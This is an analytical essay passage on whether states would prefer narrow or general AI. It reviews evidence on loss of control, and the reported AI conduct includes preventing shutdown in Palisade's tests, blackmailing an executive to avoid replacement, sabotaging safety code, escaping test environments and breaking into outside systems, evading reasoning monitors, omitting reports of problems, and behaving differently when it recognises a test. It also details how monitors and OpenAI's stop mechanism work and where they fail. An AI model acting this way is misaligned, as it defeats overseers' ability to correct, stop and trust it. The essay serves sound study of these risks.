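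Competition for shared resources carries over more directly to narrow systems, as the flash crash shows. So does the need for somebody to be responsible for the whole. Another agent can fill that role for general models, but an arsenal of narrow systems would need an office whose staff could inspect and stop any ministry's systems. The single agent's better results also count against an arsenal, since they suggest that dividing work between systems makes the results worse. However, a single general system that serves every ministry would be far more dangerous if it became disloyal.

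### Whether the failures are easier to repair

A supporter of narrow AI can reply that these failures are limited and can be repaired, because no part of the system tries to stop people from correcting it. The selling program did not try to get around the five-second pause, and Robodebt did not hide its calculations from the lawyers. A capable agent with a conflicting goal might have done both. Chin and colleagues add that people often regain control once they fix the fault, much as a driver can recover from a skid. Losing one part also does not have to mean losing the whole system. A delivery company, for example, can send another truck.

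This is a good reason to think that narrow systems carry less risk of a permanent loss of control, but a weaker reason to expect quick repairs, because people can resist correcting them. Robodebt continued for years after the legal warning, and the US military had seen its aircraft identification system fail in exercises before it failed in a war. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports a similar delay after Minab.

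Fixing a failure can also add to the number of systems. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the American command responsible for the region tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. The extra checks may catch outdated images, but officers will also have to decide how far to trust the checking system.

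Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence. Simple systems have long been able to cause such losses. Chin and colleagues also warn that trying to regain control may do more harm than the original fault. In their example, a government finds that its automated border surveillance has become unreliable and sends troops while engineers repair it. The neighbouring country mistakes this for preparation for an attack and responds. For a state that values stability, a faulty camera system could therefore be more dangerous than its number of false alarms suggests.

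Their argument refutes the claim that narrow systems are controllable simply because they are narrow, but it doesn't show that every loss of control is equally bad. In the invented example, narrow AI was worth 60 and had a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, for an expected loss of 10. An arsenal of narrow systems that failed ten times as often would be no worse if each failure caused a loss of only 100. If the chance of such a failure were 40%, the arsenal's expected value would be 60 − 40 = 20. General AI was worth 100, so the state should then prefer the arsenal only if the chance of losing control of general AI was above 8%, instead of 5%.

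This calculation holds only if failures stay small, and that depends on what the systems can do to the outside world. A program that detects missile launches and one that orders retaliation form only one pair, but a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. Putting an officer between them would help only if the officer had enough time and information to recognise the mistake.

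## How well general models have been controlled so far

A state comparing narrow systems with general ones needs to estimate how often general models get out of their operators' control. In the invented examples this number was p, and a state without a rival chose narrow AI once p passed 5%. Nobody has measured p, but two kinds of evidence are relevant. AI companies have tested and used their own models for years, with some serious failures in 2026, and since 2023 China's government has controlled what general chatbots may tell the public.

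### Experiments up to mid-2025

The most systematic review of the first kind of evidence is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. A study with an "insufficient" rating on any of these counted as speculative. Strong evidence needed a "reasonable" rating on at least two. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all:

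| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| strategic deception: misleading people to achieve something | 7 | weakly plausible |
| situational awareness: knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | weakly implausible |
| agency: planning and acting without supervision | 3 | weakly plausible |
| autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | speculative, because the studies disagree |
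| persuasion | 2 | weakly plausible |
| reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training scores it | 2 | weakly plausible |
| self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | weakly plausible |
| goal misgeneralisation: pursuing an unintended goal that looked right in training | 1 | weakly plausible |

The evidence for loss of control has been summed up as "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control, so a state can't use it as a value for p. It would fit a risk of 0.1% or 30%.

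None of the 19 studies got a "reasonable" rating for how well its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Most put a model in an artificial situation, often with heavy hints about which goal to prioritise. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully fix this, because the most realistic test of whether a dangerous model would escape is to give it the chance. They chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still found only weak support.

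The verdicts depend on how strict the raters are. A stricter rater would call nearly everything speculative except strategic deception, while a more generous one would raise agency and deception to "highly plausible". Only the verdict on situational awareness reverses, from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

The review covers models only up to mid-2025, which is a serious limitation. The longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour in March 2025 and is now 27 hours. Reassuring results about older models are now less reliable than worrying ones, because newer models may be able to complete steps towards escape that their predecessors failed at in 2025.

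### Narrow training with broad effects

One of the 19 studies is especially relevant to a government that wants to adapt a general model to a single job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and the reply contained code with a security flaw and no warning about it. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI.

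The researchers then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. In some it recommended harming people, and in others it said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws therefore can't be the whole cause. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping.

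Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. A ministry that tested such a model before using it could easily miss the problem if its tests didn't include the phrase.

Uuk and colleagues caution that the behaviour in this study may be random or inconsistent, and that it may not show a model pursuing an unintended goal. They seem right about the goal, since giving offensive answers to a questionnaire is very different from pursuing a plan. Randomness is a less convincing explanation, because the same amount of training on harmless examples did not change the model's answers.

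Later work supports the basic finding. A version of the study published in Nature in 2026 reported rates as high as 50% in some models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got rates of up to 40% using bad medical advice instead of bad code, and found the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect without specially prepared bad examples. They let a model learn to cheat on the kind of programming tasks the company uses in training. When they later asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

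The follow-ups also produced remedies. OpenAI researchers found a pattern inside the model that was linked to disreputable characters in its training text, and they could detect the problem by monitoring that pattern. Training the model on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, presumably because the model no longer learned from cheating that it was a rule-breaker.

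Developers can therefore repair this fault fairly easily once they know about it, but nobody predicted it. Extra training on one task improves a general model at that task but doesn't make it narrow, and it may change how the model behaves on everything else. A tax ministry that retrained a model on its own records would have to test much more than the model's knowledge of tax.

### Tests of the off switch

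Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, ran the best-known test of whether models let people turn them off. In 2025 its researchers asked models to solve simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down when they requested the next problem. They had enough access to the computer to prevent the shutdown.

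OpenAI's o3 model prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. With an added instruction to allow the shutdown, the model still prevented it in 7 of 100. With so few runs, the true rate with that instruction could be from about 3% to 14%.

The situation closely resembles that of the tax agent that still had returns to process, but conflicting instructions are a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The researchers had told the model to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with a prompt that said allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The models they tested then complied every time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had misjudged which instruction took priority and were not trying to survive.

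Palisade's researchers replied with a much larger study of 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Clearer instructions helped a great deal, but several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown, and in one arrangement the rate reached 97%. Models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most important rules there.

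For a government, why a model resists shutdown matters less than this dispute suggests. An off switch that works only when the operator words an instruction well is unreliable, whether the cause is a drive to survive or confusion about priorities. The cause does affect the remedy, because better instructions and training can fix confusion but might only teach a system with a goal of its own to hide it.

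Another test, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several competitors did so in about 80%. Uuk and colleagues object that the model could protect its goal only by doing harm, so the test may have measured problem-solving. They add that models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the company, which is different from wanting to survive.

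Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real or a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it classified the scenario as real, and in 6.5% of those in which it classified it as a test. Later Claude models did much better. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases, so its good results were partly due to recognising the test.

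Even a perfect test score would prove little about rare failures. A model that resists shutdown in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 100 runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, roughly the standard Tegmark wants, a developer would need about three million runs without a failure, under test conditions that match real use.

### Models that left their test environments

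In 2026, companies began to report failures outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off so that the test would be complete. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that nobody had told them to attack.

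In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time safety concerns had led it to pause any development. OpenAI paused partly because an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which its own rules required a pause. This is evidence that a written commitment can bind a company despite fierce competition. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI was already rewriting those rules. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

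The next failure came on 20 September, when a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. The model used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

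OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start over with a new run rather than resume training that model.

These incidents partly fill the gap that Uuk and colleagues found, since the models worked on real computers and some victims were real companies. They are good evidence that developers can fail to limit a capable agent, but weaker evidence of instrumental convergence. In September the model got past weak security while looking for an answer to the question it had been set, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid shutdown or gain lasting power.

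Amber Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press, argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) that describing such events with phrases such as "rogue agency" treats software as a person and misleads regulators. This is a useful warning against guessing at motives, but the failures are no less important, because a system without motives, such as a chemical plant, can still be out of control.

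TechSpot reports that in June one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and that the authorities were told only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Anthropic has admitted that its agents also left a test environment and broke into three organisations' systems.

Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from these reports because they don't know how many runs there were or how many failures nobody noticed. The companies run enormous numbers of tasks, so the handful of reported incidents might be a tiny fraction of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes regular figures on how well people oversee the company's agents.

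### A faster way to stop

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company's most advanced models now train without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that the training job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

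The stopping is done by a central system, which the company explains in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It keeps track of every research job that uses a model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or, when the risk is serious, send the job's identification number to Control Room.
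3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computers that run the model check whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has stopped the job, they refuse the request.

The whole process finishes within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The delay exists because the computers store permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it works again. A failure like the one in September, when a broken stop mechanism left a model running, would therefore halt the model under this design.

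This is close to the off switch that made Ashby's law less of a problem. But the 35 seconds start only when a monitor or a person orders a stop, and the September alert took up to 15 minutes. If the new system had been in place and the alert had triggered a stop automatically, that run might have continued for nearly 16 minutes after the problem began, instead of about two and three quarter hours. An agent taking ten actions a second could still take more than 9,000 in that time. Detecting problems sooner would now help much more than stopping faster.

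Control Room also works only on OpenAI's research computers. It can't recall a message the model has already sent, or stop a copy running elsewhere. A government that rented a model from OpenAI would depend on the company to press the switch, and one that ran an open model on its own computers would have to build a switch itself.

OpenAI does not claim that this proves safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to write a structured safety argument, or safety case, before continuing any of the most advanced training runs. It calls safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that developers did not foresee. Tegmark's proposal for numerical safety standards assumes that somebody can produce a case that rigorous.

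### How far to trust the monitors

Since stopping a model depends on noticing a problem, much of the remaining risk comes from weaknesses in monitoring. The easiest way to monitor a language model is to read its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a problem. This works only if the notes reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that they don't always accurately show a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. As the title indicates, monitoring also takes a lot of compute, so a company in a close race would be tempted to do less of it.

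The reasoning that models write out is becoming less informative. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

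Results for OpenAI's newest model are mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, it more often failed to mention that a problem, such as a missing file, had kept it from doing the work properly. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduced these omissions. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

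A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use, so the improvement in office work is harder to interpret than it looks. The evidence that models recognise tests also makes the doubts in the review about situational awareness out of date, at least on that point.

The alternative is to look inside the model, an approach called interpretability. Researchers in this field once hoped to explain a neural network completely. Anthropic's team has turned to more immediate safety work, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor models in everyday use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

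Even a good monitor can miss some harmful actions and raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of which are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would miss 10 harmful actions and raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If every alarm stopped the agent, the agent would be nearly useless. If people checked each alarm first, they would be tempted to stop reading carefully.

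As with the three auditors, adding monitors helps only if they miss different things. A monitor that reads a model's notes probably misses different things from one that examines its internal activity, which is a good reason to use both.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's experience is different because the government set limits as well as the developers. The government made companies test and register general chatbots, rather than banning them or insisting on narrow ones.

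China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before launch. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. The final rules require companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, whereas the draft required outputs to be true and accurate.

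The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the rules, mostly by making companies responsible for their own models. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also audits companies. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their filters.

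A company needs to know what counts as passing. A national standards committee set this out in February 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003, which lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of core socialist values (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial offences, such as stealing trade secrets (5)
- violations of people's rights, including privacy and reputation (7)
- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine (2)

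The company has to write banks of test questions that cover these risks, and then check samples of its model's answers:

| What the company tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers to questions about all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| questions that the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
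| questions that the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | refuses at most 5% |

The last test matters because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the other two. Its questions include ordinary ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by blocking every mention of politics. The document also requires that at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 training data items be acceptable when people check them by hand.

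A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach and took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies that want approval have good reason to follow it.

### What Chinese models refuse to say

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the results in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a peer-reviewed study in PNAS Nexus. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally in 100 separate conversations, or 14,500 answers per model. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. For questions in Chinese, the results were:

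| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. Some of these answers challenged the question, others avoided it, and a few were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

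Pan and Xu then looked for other explanations. Chinese text on the internet is already censored, so a model trained on it might know less about banned subjects. If that were the main cause, the Chinese models should have had much more trouble in Chinese than in English. They refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. Poor technology doesn't explain the refusals either, because on 30 less sensitive questions the Chinese models refused far less often and came much closer to the American models.

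Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused least. This also hints that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the difference, and a comparison at one time can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. Pan and Xu tested the models through a programming interface. Consumer apps may add further controls, such as deleting a whole conversation, so the public may see more censorship than the study found. The questions were written in June 2023, so the results don't cover newer controversies.

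A second peer-reviewed study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used a program that classified Chinese text as censored or uncensored with 91% accuracy, and found signs of bias in every model it tested. Chinese censorship may also influence models from other countries. Fortune (2026) describes research in Nature that found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in a public collection of training text. A state that controls what people publish can affect a model without regulating the company that builds it, though this research doesn't show that Beijing set out to influence American models.

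The government has therefore had considerable success in controlling models, with only modest harm to their usefulness. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an early assessment, found that the rules restricted what models said about sensitive subjects without ruining their other answers. The rules also affect some harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

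But the control is far from complete. A model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist keeps information from the user, which the censors may like, but it also breaks the same government's rule about accuracy. DeepSeek answered most of the questions, although the study can't show how many of those answers an official would have objected to. Further training can also weaken these limits in an open model, as the American company Perplexity showed in 2025 with a version of DeepSeek-R1.

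### Words and actions

China has shown that a state can make companies control what a general model says. Controlling what an AI agent does differs from this in several respects, so the same methods may not work.

A company can check a model's whole answer before the user sees it and delete it if necessary, but an agent's actions take effect as it works. Deleting the record of a payment doesn't return the money, and OpenAI couldn't undo the break-in at Hugging Face by stopping the model.

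Forbidden subjects are also easier to recognise than harmful plans. A filter can look for a dissident's name, but an agent could do serious damage through a series of steps that each look ordinary, such as reading a file, opening an account and sending a message. All 31 risks in the Chinese document concern content, so the list doesn't cover an agent that ignores a stop command or leaves the computer it is supposed to work on.

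A chatbot tested on 300 questions it should refuse can answer 15 of them and still pass. A censor can tolerate that failure rate because one forbidden answer reaches one person and rarely changes anything. But an agent with a 95% chance of staying within its limits at each step has only a 0.6% chance of staying within them throughout a 100-step task. Even at 99.9% per step, it would break a limit in about one task in ten.

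The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The model that reached the internet in September was a research model that no customer had used, so rules like China's would not have applied to it.

Some of China's methods could still be useful. A regulator that can make hundreds of companies register their chatbots could presumably make them install a halt system and report every failure, and its auditors could check that the system works. To do so, they would need to test agents doing realistic tasks and try to stop them halfway. Testing chatbots with banks of forbidden questions provides little guidance on how to design those tests or what pass mark to set.

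## What governments have chosen so far

If governments prefer narrow AI because they fear losing control of general AI, that fear should affect what they buy, fund and forbid. But a government might also choose narrow systems because general ones cost too much or because it can't get enough advanced chips to train them. All three reasons lead to the same purchases until circumstances change. A government that lacks chips will start building general systems once it has enough chips, while one that fears losing control will still refuse.

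In the earlier example, narrow AI had an expected value of 50, and general AI was worth 100 before counting the risk of losing control. Suppose general AI also costs a poorer state an extra 60. General AI is then worth at most 40 to that state, so it will buy narrow AI even if it is certain it could control general AI. Its choice is therefore not evidence that it fears losing control.

The best evidence that a state would choose narrow AI because it is easier to control would be a rich state with plenty of chips that kept general AI out of its own ministries and laboratories and gave control as the reason. A state that took the danger of losing control seriously and built general AI anyway would be the best evidence against the claim.

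### Two readings of Chinese policy

China is the main test, because Tegmark predicted that its rulers would avoid AGI to stay in control. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing wants AGI.

In *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that Chinese leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI. He relies mainly on a study session on AI that Xi Jinping held in April 2025 with the Politburo, the small group that leads the Communist Party. State television's headline on the session called for an "application-oriented approach". Rinehart also cites the 2024 meeting of the national legislature, where most delegates reportedly saw AGI as a distant goal, although some had called for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also disputes the idea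 that China is racing the United States to superintelligence.

The "AI+" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, fits this reading. It aims to put AI into science, industry, shopping, public services and government. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it China's biggest AI policy of recent years. He says Xi sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every new result by whether it brings AGI closer.

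Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues the opposite using a longer series of documents and projects:

- The cabinet's 2017 AI plan lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" as a subject for research.
- In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, which works on agents with the core mental abilities of people. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI".
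- Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and offered subsidies, some worth millions of dollars, to winners of a competition who moved their projects there.
- In April 2025 Shanghai started a programme on several kinds of general AI, including robots and systems modelled on the brain.
- In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan general and industry-specific large models together.

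CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China has not played down AGI. It finds that China pursues practical AI and AGI at the same time and supports several routes to AGI, while American companies concentrate on large language models. One route is "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. A factory robot can be both a useful product and an experiment in general AI, so a government that pays for robots doesn't have to choose between the two goals.

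Both sides cite the April 2025 Politburo session. Rinehart quotes Xi on industry and applications, while the Jamestown Foundation quotes his calls for progress in basic theory and for China to "win the advantage" in AI. Xi asked for both, so the session can't settle the dispute.

The Jamestown Foundation's case is weakest on the "AI+" plan, because none of the passages it quotes from the plan mentions AGI. They concern agents and large models, which the article treats as steps towards AGI. But a government could want language models in every factory without wanting AGI.

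The Chinese term for AGI adds to the confusion because it literally means "general artificial intelligence". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told The Diplomat's Mercy Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that authors use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably. That is good evidence about research papers, but it is less convincing for a contest that Inner Mongolia held in 2023 for applications of "general AI", which drew more than 120 companies. Nobody had AGI to apply, so the organisers probably meant general-purpose models.

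On balance, parts of the Chinese state have funded research aimed at AGI since at least 2020, but these documents don't show a crash programme to build it. The dispute matters less than it seems for the choice between narrow and general AI, because applied AI need not be narrow. The "AI+" plan sets targets of more than 70% adoption of agents and other new intelligent products by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that wanted to avoid general systems would not set such targets for agents.

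### The current five-year plan

China published its plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to encourage work on agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* shows that the Chinese original says "explore" without "actively", and adds that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

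Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the 15th Five-Year Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan had already used the same Chinese term, but to refer to a branch of theory. The new wording is closer to a goal, though the word "explore" commits the government to very little.

Other readers also noticed the plan's caution. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritizing wide use of AI over an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies had built seven of the 28 smartest language models.

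After the sentence on general AI, the Chinese government promises the "coordinated development of general-purpose large language models and industry-specific models", which is more informative for a state choosing between narrow systems and a general one. The government also plans to study whether to build very large computing clusters, which would be useful mainly for training and running large models. China is therefore keeping narrow systems for jobs such as forecasting electricity output while also developing general ones.

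The government also intends to use general models itself. The plan calls for introducing large language models in government offices in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner" and for using more AI in public security, including in command and decision-making. A ruler worried about disobedient machines would be most careful in these areas. The section on regulation provides for registration of algorithms, security assessments, monitoring and emergency response, but does not mention loss of control.

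The word "controllable" appears in the plan, in a passage about computer hardware and software, and Xi used a similar phrase at the Politburo session. In this context, "controllable" means that China should not depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Counting how often Chinese officials ask for "controllable" AI would therefore exaggerate their fear of the AI itself.

### What Beijing fears

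Chinese officials have nevertheless written about loss of control for at least two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework that appeared in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework described the possibility that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The next year's version added a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

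Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The regulator had already published guidelines for agents. Under these guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They go beyond the rules for chatbots, which cover the output a model gives the public. In writing the guidelines, the regulator also assumed that people would use agents.

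Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, 钟 (2026) sensibly concluded from the break-in that an AI given only safe instructions may still produce an unsafe result, because an agent can combine hundreds of small actions in ways its designers never imagined. 钟 shared many of Tegmark's worries but rejected refusing to develop or use AI, and instead called for faster regulation, clear limits on what agents may decide, and records of what they do.

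The commentary also blames the accident on America's market-led approach, which it says pays too little attention to safety. Chinese officials can therefore take loss of control seriously and still use it to criticise the United States. In September, when American AI companies warned that AI might destroy humanity and called for slower development, China dismissed this as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic. Beijing may still consider the risk real, since a country that is behind has reason to suspect that the leader wants a slowdown to preserve its lead.

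The same month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention extinction. He worried most that people might use deepfakes and influence campaigns to damage social stability. His next concerns were cyberattacks and the theft of personal data. This counts against the claim that a state seeking stability would avoid general AI. The minister responsible for stability worried more about hostile people using AI than about AI that disobeys, and a government can respond to hostile people by getting better AI of its own.

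Some Chinese researchers want more restraint. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The state-owned newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that an article in Qiushi in mid-November 2026 warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Sheehan considers this the strongest language about the risk to humanity that has appeared in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

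The article might represent only the journal's opinion, and it contains no call to slow down. It is good evidence that part of the Party now takes the danger seriously, as Tegmark expected. He also expected leaders who understood the danger to keep AGI out of their country, but the article gives no sign of that.

### Chinese companies and self-improving models

An intelligence explosion would probably start with AI that builds better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Chinese companies are openly working towards it. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), considers it a critical route to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy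 grail*, describes Chinese developers as trying to close a gap with Anthropic.

DeepSeek has similar ambitions. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, showed that he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics adds that Moonshot AI has the same goal. He admits that he is unusual in thinking Chinese companies are so committed to it.

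The state may not want what these companies want, but it has ways to stop them. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's enormous share sale two days before trading was due to start. If the leadership thought self-improving AI threatened its rule, it could presumably tell a few laboratories to stop. So far it has regulated their products and let the research continue.

This can be explained without assuming that governments have decided to pursue AGI. Officials may not expect the companies to succeed soon, and so see no urgent need to forbid anything. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A government with the same beliefs might expect a general system to be about as hard to control as a very able employee.

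### How much the chip shortage explains

American export controls limit China's access to the best chips for training AI. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in a Party magazine, 杨 (2026) admits that foreign control of high-end training chips remains a bottleneck. The article argues that the shortage could push China away from the Western habit of adding more computing power and towards using its many factories to improve its models.

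The article comes close to defining tool AI. It argues that people really want technology that extends human abilities and the will of society, not another "mind" that is independent of them. But it also supports machines developing from passive tools into agents that work alongside people, so its applied path is not narrow.

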